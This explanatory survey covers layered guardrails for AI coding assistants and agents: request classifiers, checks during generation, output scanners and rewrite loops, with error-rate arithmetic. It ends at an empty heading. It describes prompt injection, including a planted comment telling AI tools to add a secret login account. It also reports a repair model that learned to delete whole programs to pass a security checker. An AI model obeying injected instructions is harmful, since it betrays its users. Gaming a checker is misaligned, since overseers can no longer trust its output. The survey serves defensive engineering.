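# Layered guardrails for AI coding systems: checks on requests, on code generation and on finished code

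## What the layers guard against and how their errors are counted

AI coding systems write or change software in response to requests in ordinary language. Some are assistants that answer with a block of code for the user to copy. Others are coding agents, which open a project's files, edit them, run commands and test the result with little supervision. Nearly all run on a large language model, which learns from vast amounts of text and code to predict what comes next. A guardrail is a check that the system's maker or operator adds to stop it from causing harm. Layered guardrails check the system before the model writes anything, while it writes, and once the code exists.

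These automatic checks matter more now that developers review a shrinking share of code changes, because a flaw the checks miss has a fair chance of reaching users. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, 68% of whom used coding agents daily at work, and a report from Google that agents generate 75% of its new code.

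### Four harms

A malicious request asks for help with an attack, for example by asking for a program that records another person's keystrokes and sends them to a remote server. The harm lies in the user's intent, and the quality of the code hardly matters. The Amazon Nova AI Challenge, a 2025 contest, set automated attackers from five university teams against coding assistants from five others. Its organisers, Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, counted any code that an assistant gave in reply to a malicious request as a failure, even if the code was harmless (*Amazon Nova AI Challenge*, 2025).

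Vulnerable code contains a security flaw, usually in response to an innocent request. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025), which describes Meta's open-source guardrail framework, gives a typical case. A developer asks an agent to let a program filter its users by email domain. The agent finds a popular example online that puts whatever a visitor types directly into a database query. The filter works, but a visitor who types SQL, the language of the query, instead of a domain can change what the query does and perhaps read private records. This weakness, called SQL injection, is number 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the public catalogue of software weakness types. The usual fix is a parameterised query, which sends the visitor's text to the database separately, as data that cannot alter the command.

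Current models still make these mistakes. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) turned 150 real vulnerabilities into 450 programming tasks whose instructions never mention security. Six frontier agents wrote working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but the best of them, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure on only 25.1%. The benchmark deliberately favours difficult cases, so that figure is not an estimate of the rate in everyday programming.

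Coding agents are more likely to write insecure code when similar code in the project is already insecure. Sun and colleagues gave agents non-malicious requests to fill the same gap in real C and C++ projects, and varied only whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. When it was insecure, the share of secure results was lower by an average of 35.4 percentage points across five models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%. The test used only 20 pairs of tasks, but the share fell for every model.

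Copied code can create legal duties even when it is secure. Suppose a developer asks for a routine that compresses images, and the model returns an almost line-for-line copy of a function from a project under the GNU General Public License. A company that ships the function inside a closed product may have to give its customers source code that it meant to keep private.

Prompt injection hides instructions in text that a model reads, to divert it from the user's task. For example, a developer might ask an agent to fix a failing test, and the agent might open a library file where a stranger has left a comment telling AI tools to add a secret account to the login code. The user is innocent, and the attacker never interacts with the system directly.

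### Three points of control

Guardrails can act at input, during generation or at output. The Nova challenge allowed teams to use all three. They could classify or rewrite the incoming prompt, change the model's standing instructions or retrain it, and edit its answer with rules or small auxiliary models.

An input check runs before any code exists, so it can examine only the request, the conversation so far and, in an agent, any file or web page that the model is about to read. A common input check is an intent classifier, a model that sorts requests by apparent purpose, for example into benign, sensitive and malicious. In the LlamaFirewall scenario, the input scanner correctly passes both the request to filter users by email domain, which contains nothing to flag, and the web page with the insecure example, which contains no hidden instruction. A later check finds the flaw when it examines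 the query that the agent has written.

A contest entry shows how large this blind spot can be. A team at the Czech Technical University built AlquistCoder for the Nova challenge, with one classifier in front of an 8-billion-parameter coding model and another behind it. Kobza, Černý and colleagues, in *AlquistCoder*, report that the input classifier blocked 95% of the requests from an in-house attack program, most of which asked openly for malicious help. Of the prompts that rival teams sent in the tournaments, it blocked 14.5%, marked 4.5% as sensitive and let 81% through. Kobza and colleagues defend most of those passes. The rivals had mainly asked for ordinary programming tasks that invite insecure solutions, and a secure answer to such a task does no harm. (The same name belongs to a separate model with 3.8 billion parameters, the subject of a later journal article by Kobza, Černý and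 colleagues (2026), also titled *AlquistCoder*.)

During generation, the model uses the request, the parts of the project it has read, and any written rules the developer supplies. Developers can also train the model beforehand to change its behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on requests paired with the answers the developer wants. After enough pairs, the model tends to treat similar requests the same way, for instance by writing parameterised queries. Preference training uses two answers to the same request, one marked as better, and adjusts the model to favour that answer. Kobza and colleagues added preference training because good examples alone do not explicitly teach a model what to avoid.

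A model may not use the information it has. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to review vulnerable code the agents had just written, they identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. This is a good reason to review the finished code separately, even with the same model.

Output checks examine the finished code. Static analysis looks for flaws in the source without running it, and can, for example, spot a query that the program assembles from pasted text. Dynamic testing runs the code, usually in an isolated environment, to see whether a suspected flaw is real. In *False Security Confidence in Benign LLM Code Generation*, Ren (2026) identifies flaws that static analysers miss but running the program exposes, and considers them the most deceptive because the code works and the tools report nothing. A third kind of output check compares the code with an index of published projects. Only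 this kind is likely to find the copied image routine, because the request was ordinary and a secure function gives a security analyser nothing to flag.

An output check often lacks information about what the code is for. A program that scans a network for open ports can be identical whether an administrator or an intruder asked for it. The check may also lack the policy that the code ought to enforce. Wu and colleagues found that agents secured 34.3% of attempts at tasks involving memory safety, where the defence is a local check such as a bounds test, but 0.7% where the danger was disclosure of information. Deciding which data a response may reveal depends on a rule that was not included in the task, and an analyser with only the code would lack that rule too.

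Injected instructions can appear at any of these points, so Chennabasappa and colleagues assign three scanners to malicious code that arrives through them. One inspects incoming text, one audits the agent's reasoning for a change of goal, and one analyses the code. Their framework has no scanner for licensed code.

### Counting the errors

A check either flags an item or lets it pass, and the item is either harmful or acceptable, so there are four possible outcomes. The invented counts below show these outcomes for an intent classifier that has processed 1,000 requests.

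| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 72 (true positives) | 8 (false negatives) | 80 |
| Acceptable | 46 (false positives) | 874 (true negatives) | 920 |
| Total | 118 | 882 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the check catches, here 72 of 80, or 90%. The false negative rate is the share it misses, 8 of 80, or 10%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable items that it wrongly flags, 46 of 920, or 5%. Users experience false positives as over-refusal, the refusal of legitimate requests. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, 72 of 118, or 61%. Accuracy is a poor guide to these errors because a check that flagged nothing would still be right about 920 of the 1,000 requests, or 92%.

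Recall and the false positive rate each concern one row of the table, so they stay put if the mix of requests changes. Precision combines the rows and does not. If *r* is recall, *f* the false positive rate and *π* the share of items that are harmful, then

precision = *rπ* / (*rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)).

With the same classifier and an even split of malicious and acceptable requests, precision is 95%. At a malicious share of 8%, as in the table, it is 61%. At 1% it is 15%: of 10,000 requests, the classifier catches 90 of the 100 malicious ones and also flags 495 of the acceptable ones. Precision falls because there are more acceptable requests to flag by mistake, even though the classifier's error rates stay the same. Psychologists call the failure to allow for this the base-rate fallacy. People commit it when they test a guardrail on a balanced benchmark and expect the same precision when ordinary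 developers use it.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models predict harmful behaviour, calculates precision on the assumption that 8% of cases are harmful. The figure comes from earlier studies of how often real users send malicious queries, and the paper treats it as the closest available proxy. None of the models tested combined a low false negative rate with good precision at that rate of harmful cases. The rate in a company's internal coding tool could well be lower.

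Most classifiers produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which the system blocks. A lower threshold catches more harm but also blocks more legitimate work. Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds by the AUC, which is the chance that a random harmful item scores higher than a random acceptable one. Classifiers with similar AUCs can still perform very differently at a particular threshold. On English jailbreak prompts, which try to talk a model out of its rules, Chennabasappa and colleagues report an AUC of 0.987 for the first version of Meta's PromptGuard classifier and 0.98 for the larger model of the second version. When each was set to wrongly flag 1% of benign prompts, the older one caught 21.2% of the attacks and the newer one 97.5%.

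The choice of denominator also matters when testing code. Ren proposes counting insecure programs as a share of the programs that work, since those are the ones people will trust. Suppose a model writes working code on 90 of 100 tasks, and the code is also secure on 25 of them, which is roughly the best result from Wu and colleagues. The 65 programs that work but are insecure make up 65% of all attempts and 72% of the working programs.

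### Why a measured rate may not carry over

Recall and the false positive rate depend on what the harmful and acceptable items look like, though not on how common harm is. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, assembled 18 datasets of malicious and benign prompts and trained classifiers on the internal activations of language models. One classifier reached an AUC of 0.996 in the usual test, where training and test prompts come from the same datasets, but 0.912 when Fomin held each dataset out of training and tested on it. For the six datasets with an official test split, accuracy was between 1.2 and 25.4 points lower under the stricter test. At one fixed threshold, the classifier's false positive rate was 0.4% on a set of general questions and instructions and 17.4% on a set of company emails.

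One possible cause is how such benchmarks are built. Eleven of Fomin's datasets each contained only malicious or only benign examples, so a classifier could score well by recognising a dataset's format without learning anything about attacks. Fomin does not conclude that this is the cause, because disabling the features that looked like shortcuts barely changed the result.

Developers who work on security are especially likely to encounter false positives because their legitimate prompts resemble attacks. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested prompt-injection detectors on benign, security-related prompts from public collections. A detector with an F1 score (a joint measure of precision and recall) above 0.98 on its own test data wrongly flagged about a third of them. Shire and Kim chose these prompts to provoke errors, so this rate does not predict the rate for normal traffic. None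 of the three detectors they trained could reach both an F1 of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 10% or less on the difficult prompts, at any threshold. They also point out that a user can argue with a model that refuses, but not with a detector that blocks the prompt before it reaches the model.

Recall can fall while the false positive rate hardly changes, and an operator who watches only for user complaints would not notice the drop. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3, a content-safety classifier from Meta, caught 85% of a curated set of violations and wrongly blocked 9% of acceptable items. It caught 54% of injected instructions in AgentDojo, a test environment for agents, and wrongly blocked 10% of acceptable items there.

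A developer can deliberately build such a shift into the test. For classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a validation set whose short benign prompts were unrelated to coding and a test set whose short benign prompts were all about coding. The false positive rate on those test prompts therefore measures how often the classifiers flag legitimate programming requests that weren't used to set the threshold.

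## How one request passes through a layered system

The rules of the Nova challenge shaped AlquistCoder. Sahai and colleagues gave every defending team the same coding model and a limit of 45 seconds per reply. The smaller models around it could have at most 800 million parameters in total. Teams could run versions of the coding model one after another, but could not generate several answers in parallel and pick the best. The rules also banned static analysers while a system was running, although the organisers used one, Amazon CodeGuru, to score the code.

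### AlquistCoder step by step

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that lists the customers whose email addresses end in a given domain. The request goes to the planner, a small program that passes messages between the models. The planner adds the earlier turns of the conversation, because a user can spread a harmful task over several innocent-looking messages. It then sends everything to the intent classifier, which labels the request benign, sensitive or malicious.

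This request is benign, so the planner tells the coding model to answer in full. If the user had asked for a keylogger, the classifier should have labeled the request malicious. The planner would then have told the coding model to write a polite refusal and sent it to the user with no further check. In Kobza and colleagues' architecture diagram, the coding model receives only the refusal instructions on this route, not the user's message, so a jailbreak in the message would have no influence on the refusal.

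The sensitive label covers security topics that call for special handling. For these requests, the planner prompts for a short answer without detailed explanation, on the premise that this gives an attacker less to exploit. Kobza and colleagues did not test that premise separately. The route also depends on the coding model following its prompt. After supervised fine-tuning, the model still misinterpreted the tag that sets the level of detail and sometimes wrote too much, so the team added preference training to correct this.

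A simple rule then looks for code in the answer. If there is some, the output classifier labels it safe or vulnerable. The planner delivers safe code and sends vulnerable code back to the coding model for a rewrite, at most twice. (The paper's abstract describes rewriting until the answer is safe, and Sahai and colleagues mention a single attempt, but the team's account of the architecture gives two.)

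If the classifier flags code without identifying a specific weakness, the coding model receives a general prompt with about twenty precautions, such as preventing SQL injection, setting connection timeouts and avoiding hardcoded passwords. If the customer function has an unsafe database query, the model has to identify the query as the problem on its own.

The output classifier checks for vulnerabilities, regardless of the code's purpose. If the intent classifier labels a malicious request as benign, the only remaining defence is the coding model's refusal training.

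### The cost of the unchecked last rewrite

After the second rewrite, the planner delivers the code without checking it again. Answers get a second rewrite only if the classifier has flagged them twice, so they include the flaws that are hardest for the model to repair. Kobza and colleagues limit the rewrites to keep response times acceptable, but do not report how many answers reach the limit.

A hypothetical batch of 1,000 answers with code, 100 of them vulnerable, gives a rough idea of the downside. Suppose each rewrite repairs half of the vulnerable answers it receives and never damages a secure one. The classifier has a false negative rate of 34% and a false positive rate of 10%, as Kobza and colleagues report.

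| Stage | Vulnerable answers missed and delivered | Vulnerable answers flagged | Secure answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check | 34 | 66 | 90 |
| Second check, after one rewrite | 11 | 22 | 12 |

The second rewrite fixes 11 of the remaining 22 vulnerable answers, and the planner delivers the other 11. In total, 56 vulnerable answers reach users. The classifier missed 45 of them, and nothing checked the other 11 after the last rewrite. About a third of the 34 unchecked answers are vulnerable, compared with a tenth of the original drafts.

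A third check would catch about 7 of those 11, and classifying an answer is quick compared with writing one. But the system would then need another way to handle flagged answers, such as a warning or a refusal. Better recall would help more than a third check in this example. In practice, the second check may also catch fewer flaws than the table shows, because a classifier that misses a flaw once is likely to miss it again in a similar rewrite.

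### When rewriting removes a defence

The example assumed that rewriting never damages secure code. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) tested repeated rewriting in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*. They had models revise 24 small Python and Java programs ten times each, starting from versions with defences and tests in place. The models were told to add features, improve speed, harden security or make vaguer improvements.

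With GPT-4o, 43.7% of the 96 runs ended with more weaknesses than they began with, as counted by the static analyser Semgrep. Even when the instructions were to harden security, 28.6% ended with more. In a second experiment that counted only serious flaws, the share of runs that got worse was lower, ranging from 4.2% for DeepSeek-V3 to 10.5% for GPT-5-Nano.

Chen and colleagues tested a gate that rejects any rewrite that adds a Semgrep warning. With GPT-5-Nano writing the code, no run ended with more serious Semgrep findings than at the start. They then had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, review the code for weaknesses that Semgrep does not cover. These had increased in 20.8% of the runs with the gate and 12.5% of the runs without it. In one case, the model was asked to simplify the code and deleted a function that validated user input. Semgrep raised no warning because the database queries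 were still parameterised.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the gate encourages larger changes because the model treats a clean scan as proof of safety. The evidence is thin. The percentages imply about 20 runs with the gate against 12 without it, out of 96, a gap that chance could produce, and a gate that combined Semgrep with the program's tests had the same 12.5% rate as no gate. The results do show that an analyser can report no deterioration while the code loses defences.

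Their own method did much better, at 2.1%. It lists the defences already in the code, such as validation functions and permission checks, and rejects any rewrite that removes an important one. It also runs the tests, compares Semgrep results and limits the size of each change.

*Secure and Useful Models are Reasonable*, by Naik, Xie and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon, describes a more extreme version of the problem. The team was training a model to repair vulnerable code for the Nova challenge and at first rewarded it only for code that passed CodeGuru. The model quickly learned to delete the whole program. The team then added a second model to score how well each repair preserved what the code did.

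AlquistCoder makes at most two rewrites, both aimed at security, so the rates from ten rounds of general editing do not apply to it. But it doesn't compare a rewrite with the previous draft or run tests, so it could miss a deleted safeguard or a broken feature. Its general rewrite prompt may also waste attempts. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, 52.7% of retries after a rejection succeeded when the model was given lessons from earlier failures, compared with 23.2% when it wasn't.

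### How the other teams arranged their checks

All five defending teams trained the coding model to be safer, but they put different checks around it.

| Team | Before or while answering | After answering |
|---|---|---|
| Czech Technical University | A classifier chooses one of three prompts | A classifier flags vulnerable code for up to two rewrites |
| Carnegie Mellon | An optional sanitiser blocks obvious attacks; a moderator answers or refuses | A refiner repairs code; a pattern filter replaces common unsafe calls |
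| Columbia | A generator reasons about intent, then answers or refuses | A guard looks for malicious content; a fixer repairs code |
| Virginia Tech | A refusal model screens the request; a second model writes the code | No separate check |
| Illinois | Simple rules screen the request | Simple rules screen the answer |

Carnegie Mellon's moderator is a version of the coding model that reasons about a safety policy before it responds. The refiner then examines each block of code as a whole. Naik and colleagues separated the two jobs because a model writes code one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and whether an early line is safe can depend on lines the model has not yet written.

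Columbia's system, described in *SECURELION* by Peng, Zhao and colleagues, has a second check on malicious content, which AlquistCoder lacks. Its output guard reads the answer but not the request, so a cover story in the request cannot influence it directly. Peng and colleagues replayed 5,000 turns of attacks from the third tournament. The generator gave 523 malicious answers alone and 200 with the guard. The share of coding problems solved, as judged by test cases, fell from 52.5% to 51.1%.

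Zeng, Dabas and colleagues at Virginia Tech (2025) found that models trained to refuse malicious requests tended to write less secure code, and that models trained to write secure code tended to be worse at refusing. *Data is All You Need (Almost)* therefore describes a system that chains two models, one trained for each task. The refusal model first writes up to 100 tokens in response to the request. If they include a word such as "sorry", "cannot" or "unable", the user receives a fixed refusal. Otherwise the original request goes unchanged to the secure-code model. The fixed wording gives an attacker no clues for a follow-up, but the keyword test is crude. It would block a harmless request if the refusal model explained within those 100 tokens that a Python tuple "cannot" change, and it would let a malicious request through if the model refused in unexpected words.

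The Illinois team, PurpCorn-PLAN, had some of the lightest guardrails. Sahai and colleagues report that its input rules looked for signs such as text imitating a conversation marker or code in a language other than Python. The team put most of its effort into training and won the defenders' contest, according to the ACTION Institute, which had two members on the team. Kobza and colleagues came second with AlquistCoder. We cannot tell from the ranking how much any guardrail contributed, because the teams also trained their models differently.

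### Block, reroute, repair or warn

The contest's scoring heavily penalized teams for blocking legitimate requests. Sahai and colleagues multiplied the share of conversations a team defended by the fourth power of its utility, which measured how well the system handled legitimate requests relative to the original model. A team that lost a tenth of its utility lost about a third of its score. In the first tournament, a team that defended 87.1% of conversations but kept only 74.7% of its utility scored 27.1, while a team that defended 50.3% with no loss of utility scored 50.3.

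Blocking makes sense when the request itself is harmful. If someone asks for a keylogger to spy on another person, no version of the code would be acceptable. Blocking makes less sense when an innocent request gets a flawed answer. Peng and colleagues found vulnerable code throughout the original model's answers to ordinary requests, and chose to repair it because removing it would have made the assistant much less useful.

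Repair can also break code or change it needlessly. Columbia's fixer cut the number of vulnerable answers by 76%, but the share of coding problems solved fell from 52.5% to 48.6%. A version trained without examples of secure code to leave unchanged cut vulnerabilities by 83%, but solved only 34.4% of the problems. Much of the damage therefore came from editing code that needed no repair.

Carnegie Mellon's refiner avoided that loss on a similar test. It also repaired 84% to 89% of the vulnerable drafts in four sets of contest logs. CodeGuru checked those repairs, but it had also supplied part of the training reward, so a different analyser might find more flaws. Naik and colleagues expect lower rates against attackers who adapt to the refiner.

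Rerouting, as in AlquistCoder's sensitive path, suits requests whose purpose is unclear. The user still gets an answer, but a legitimate security engineer may get less detail than their work requires.

A warning leaves the code intact and tells the user what the check found. It does the least harm when the check is wrong, and works best for a user who can judge the finding. Sahai and colleagues point out that coding assistants also attract people without the experience to spot a vulnerability, and such users may not know what to do with a warning. A warning would not have helped in the contest, because vulnerable code counted as a failure regardless of what came with it.

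### Order, delay and streaming

A quick first check can save running slower ones later, but only on the requests it stops. Carnegie Mellon's sanitiser needed just one token to answer yes or no, and stopped 5% to 7% of tournament conversations, so it could save at most about that share of the later work. The team dropped the sanitiser when it gained more computing power for the final rounds.

A front check also adds false positives. Naik and colleagues report 94% precision and 69.8% recall for the sanitiser on a test set with roughly equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, which implies a false positive rate of about 4.5%. At that rate, if only 8% of requests were malicious, precision would be about 58%. The sanitiser also blocked requests that explicitly asked for Python's `os` library, which can run system commands but has many ordinary uses.

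The refiner roughly doubled the Carnegie Mellon system's response time. In the third tournament it often wrote very long code, and about 13% of the system's sessions failed, mainly because of timeouts. The share of conversations defended fell from 86.6% in the second tournament to 75%, although the system resisted malicious requests and avoided vulnerable code about as well as before. The team later trained the refiner to write shorter code, which eliminated the timeouts in the team's own tests.

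Many assistants stream their answers, showing the text as the model writes it, so a check that waits for the complete answer comes after the user has seen the code and perhaps copied it. Checking during streaming can stop an answer earlier, but the code is still unfinished. For example, a check might flag a database connection as never closed when the code that closes it comes ten lines later.

Repeated checks also increase how much the scanner has to read. If it rereads everything written so far after every 50 tokens, it reads 6,800 tokens in total for an 800-token answer, 8.5 times the answer's length. For an 8,000-token file, it reads 644,000, about 80 times the length. Scanning only the newest 50 tokens avoids the repetition but misses a flaw that starts with user input in one part and ends in an unsafe query in another. A compromise is to stream the explanation but hold back each block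 of code until it is complete and a scanner has checked it. The user waits longer for the code, but the scanner reads each block once, in full.

### When a check cannot finish

A check can crash, run out of time or return something unusable. A system that fails open delivers the answer anyway, and one that fails closed withholds it. AlquistCoder in effect fails open on its last rewrite, because the planner delivers the code without confirmation that the repair worked.

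Carnegie Mellon's refiner also fails open. If it returns no valid code, the system keeps the original. Naik and colleagues trained the refiner to return no code when the original is secure, so the system treats a failed repair the same as a decision that no repair is needed. The pattern filter that runs after it provides some protection by replacing common unsafe calls, such as `os.system`, with predefined fixes.

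Columbia gave each component a time budget and ran it as a separate process that the system could kill. This stops one slow model from using up the whole 45 seconds, but the designer still has to decide what the user receives when a guard or fixer does not finish. Returning nothing was no safer in the contest, where a failed session counted against the defender just as a successful attack did.

When retries run out, Chen and colleagues' method fails closed by discarding the rewrite and returning to the last version that passed its checks. As a result, it completed only 77.1% of the requested changes, compared with 100% for the unprotected model. Returning to an earlier version works well for an agent editing an existing project, but an assistant answering a first request has no earlier version, so it can fail closed only by withholding the code.

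## Classifying the request before code is written

In AlquistCoder, one label from the intent classifier determines whether the user gets a full answer, a short one or a refusal. The classifier's only input is the user's messages, and it checks them only for a harmful purpose. Scanners such as PromptGuard 2, which look for injected instructions, are a separate kind of input check.

### Building AlquistCoder's classifier

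Kobza and colleagues built the classifier on ModernBERT Large, an encoder. An encoder reads a whole text at once and converts it into numbers that summarise it, whereas a coding model writes one token after another. They also tried two older encoders, BERT and DeBERTaV3, but chose ModernBERT because it accepts much longer texts, runs more efficiently and was originally trained on a large amount of programming material.

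The classifier assigns each request a probability for each of three labels: benign, sensitive and malicious. The penalty for each training example is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. For a malicious request, the penalty is 1.6 if the classifier gives the malicious label a probability of 20%, and 0.1 if it gives 90%. The penalty does not depend on how the remaining probability is split between the two wrong labels. Training therefore penalizes mistaking a keylogger request for a benign one no more than mistaking it for a sensitive one, although the user gets a full answer after the first mistake and only a brief one after the second.

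The team trained the classifier on about 220,000 samples, most of them synthetic. It started with a list of topics, from general programming to cybersecurity, which it calls a constitution although the list contains no rules about what to allow. Claude 3.5 wrote requests on these topics, and a second round of prompts produced disguised versions, for example with irrelevant context or a claim that the work was research. Another language model then corrected the labels, so that model largely determined which requests counted as sensitive and which as malicious. The team also added a smaller number of requests from the coding model's training data.

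Every sample contains only user messages. This made long conversations easier to generate, because they didn't need plausible assistant replies, and it leaves less text to classify when the system is running. Some conversations combine unrelated requests so that the classifier learns to spot a malicious request among harmless ones. Others include a follow-up, such as a request for code for "the above idea", that makes sense only with the earlier message.

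Conversations are hardest to classify when their purpose is clear only from all the requests together. A user might ask for code that encrypts a file, then for a way to apply it to every folder, and then for a screen that demands payment. Each piece of code has innocent uses, but together they make ransomware.

A classifier that does not see the assistant's replies cannot interpret requests that depend on them, such as "do the second one" after the assistant has suggested two approaches.

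### How it performed

Kobza and colleagues tested the classifier on three sets of legitimate requests from the contest's organisers. It scored 100% on algorithmic problems, 98.5% on general coding help and 99.7% on conversations about security concepts, so the false positive rate was at most 1.5% on each set. The team describes these scores in terms of refusals, which may leave out cases where a legitimate user got the shorter answer reserved for sensitive requests.

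These sets also leave out the legitimate requests that are hardest to classify, which ask for working security code. The security conversations in the sets asked for explanations instead. The complete system did much worse on a public test of legitimate cybersecurity requests, refusing 12% of them.

The classifier blocked 95% of malicious requests from the team's own attack program, which used GPT-4o-mini to send either a single malicious request or a series of messages following a five-step plan. It blocked only 14.5% of real prompts from rival teams and let 81% through.

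Kobza and colleagues consider most of those passes correct, since a secure answer to an ordinary programming task does no harm. Blocking such prompts would also have blocked developers who needed the same function. Even when a prompt openly asked for an insecure implementation, the team preferred to answer with a secure one. This policy is reasonable for vulnerable code, since the harm depends on what the coding model writes, but it relies more on the coding model and the output classifier.

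The 14.5% is a block rate, and calculating recall from it requires knowing what share of the prompts were malicious. Assuming every block was correct, recall would be about 73% if 20% of the prompts were malicious and about 36% if 40% were. Kobza and colleagues do not report that share, so their defence of the classifier is plausible but hard to check.

### Training on what to allow

An intent classifier can learn to rely on vocabulary. If nearly every training example that mentions malware is malicious, the classifier may block a developer who wants to remove malware from a server. One remedy is to write down what the classifier should allow as well as what it should block, and train it on examples of both.

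Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used this approach at Anthropic to block information about chemical weapons. Their constitution lists, in ordinary language, kinds of content that are restricted (such as purifying restricted chemicals) or permitted (such as explaining household chemicals). They deliberately made some permitted entries resemble restricted ones. For example, the list permits "developing release systems for a computer program" but restricts doing so for a weapon.

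A language model without refusal training writes requests and answers for every category. Anthropic's team then varies these by translating, paraphrasing and adding known jailbreak techniques. The team trains one classifier on the resulting requests and another on the answers.

Training on permitted examples also helps the classifier catch attacks. Suppose it gives a harmless question about storing bleach a score of 0.8 and a disguised attack 0.7. To allow the bleach question, the operator has to set the blocking threshold above 0.8, which also lets the attack through. If training on permitted chemistry lowers the bleach question's score to 0.2, the operator can set the threshold at 0.5 and block only the attack.

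Sharma and colleagues tested the effect of the examples generated from the permitted list by removing them while keeping a fixed pool of other benign text. Including the examples improved robustness to jailbreaks by more than 40%. In early experiments, the team could also reduce false positives by adding wrongly blocked topics to the permitted list and retraining the classifier.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a publicly downloadable classifier from Astroware AI. It extends the method to 29 harmful areas, including offensive cyber activity. For each narrow type of harmful request, the developers generated a legitimate request on the same topic that shared much of the vocabulary. For example, a request for help with arson has a counterpart about investigating fires, and both may mention accelerants. Permitted cybersecurity requests include those about authorised testing, incident response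 and defensive analysis of malware.

The developers also applied the same disguises to harmful and legitimate requests, so that a role-play scenario or a block of code would not in itself be a sign of harm. Legitimate requests that resemble harmful ones make up 48% of the training data, and harmful requests make up 35%. The remaining 17% are everyday requests, including programming questions, meant to prevent mistakes on ordinary traffic.

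### Checking a flag before blocking

A second classifier can also reduce false positives. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's successor to the 2025 system. A first classifier that uses little compute checks every conversation and sends suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, which decides whether to block. In one version, the first classifier sent on about 10% of traffic. It can raise many false alarms because a flag at this stage does not stop the answer. But it must miss very few attacks, since the stronger classifier does not check the conversations that the first one lets through.

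The new system also keeps checking the conversation while the model answers, and judges the answer together with the request. This helps when an attacker scatters a harmful request across harmless text, or asks for an answer in coded language that makes sense only alongside the request. In one comparison, attackers found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries to a classifier of this kind, compared with 13 in 695,000 queries to a system with separate input and output classifiers. That is about half the rate, though two cases are too few for a precise estimate.

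### False positive rates so far

The rates below come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the systems. The figures for live traffic count refusals or flags, which approximate false positives only if nearly all users have legitimate purposes.

| Classifier | What it was tested on | Blocked or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AlquistCoder | Legitimate coding requests and security questions | 0% to 1.5% |
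| Anthropic, 2025 prototype | Claude.ai traffic | About 44% |
| Anthropic, later 2025 version | Claude.ai traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without it |
| Anthropic, later 2025 version | Users' chemistry conversations | 3.4 percentage points more than without it |
| Anthropic, later 2025 version | Difficult chemistry questions | 26% |
| Anthropic, 2026 version | Live traffic | 0.05% |
| HaloGuard, smaller model | Seven general safety benchmarks | 4.3% |
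| HaloGuard, smaller model | English prompts in a multilingual comparison | 22.1% |

Only AlquistCoder's figures come from tests that focus on coding requests. Claude.ai users do ask for code, but the Anthropic classifiers in the table look for information about weapons of mass destruction. The 2025 constitution for chemical weapons lists creating a computer virus or a ransomware attack among the things the classifier should not flag. Sharma and colleagues included such entries to teach the classifier to focus on chemical weapons. We can therefore infer little from its low false positive rate about how often a classifier for cyberattacks would wrongly flag programmers' requests.

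The chemistry results are still a reason for caution in security work. The same classifier refused only about 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000 from general traffic, an increase of 0.38 percentage points, but it wrongly flagged 26% of the difficult chemistry questions. Shire and Kim saw the same pattern with security prompts. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, which suggests that limited technical understanding is part of the problem.

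HaloGuard covers cyber misuse, but none of its seven benchmarks is specifically about code. The smaller model missed 9.5% of harmful prompts on them. If 8% of requests were malicious, about 65% of the requests it flagged would be malicious. In the multilingual comparison, it missed 0.3% of harmful English prompts but wrongly flagged many more safe ones, so at the same malicious share, about 28% of flagged requests would be malicious. *HaloGuard 1.0* gives the larger model's average false positive rate as 3.5% in one place and 4.7% in another.

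The classifier's developers reviewed a large sample of its apparent errors and attributed 77% of the misses to incorrect benchmark labels. They judged the errors against their own constitution, which favours their classifier, but still accepted that nearly all the false positives were real mistakes, attributing only 3% to the labels.

Long requests are another problem, because programmers often paste in a lot of code. HaloGuard's developers trained it on inputs of up to 1,200 tokens. For longer inputs, they propose dividing the text into overlapping sections and flagging the whole input if any section looks unsafe, mainly for monitoring after the fact. More sections mean more chances of a false alarm. If each of four sections had a 4.3% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance for the whole input would be 16%. Overlapping sections are likely to produce some of the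 same errors, so the real increase should be smaller. The method can also miss a harmful purpose that is clear only from several sections together.

### When defenders and attackers send the same request

A classifier given only the request cannot distinguish between users who send exactly the same words, however well it is trained. Suppose 1,000 people send the same request for a program that shows whether a published vulnerability can be exploited on a server, and 950 want to test their own systems while 50 want to break into someone else's. Blocking the request wrongly refuses 950 people, and allowing it helps 50 attackers.

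Asking users to explain their purpose helps only a little, because an attacker can claim to have permission. HaloGuard's paired examples don't solve this either, because its developers wrote the legitimate versions from a defender's or scholar's point of view and excluded operational detail. These examples can teach a classifier to distinguish a question about detecting an attack from a request to carry one out. But an authorised tester may need working attack code, and so may make the same request as an intruder.

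The system can respond to a flagged request with something between full help and refusal. AlquistCoder gives a short answer to sensitive requests. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a system that passed flagged requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user about the change. A developer whose request is wrongly flagged still gets help, though perhaps not enough for a difficult security task.

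### Verifying the user

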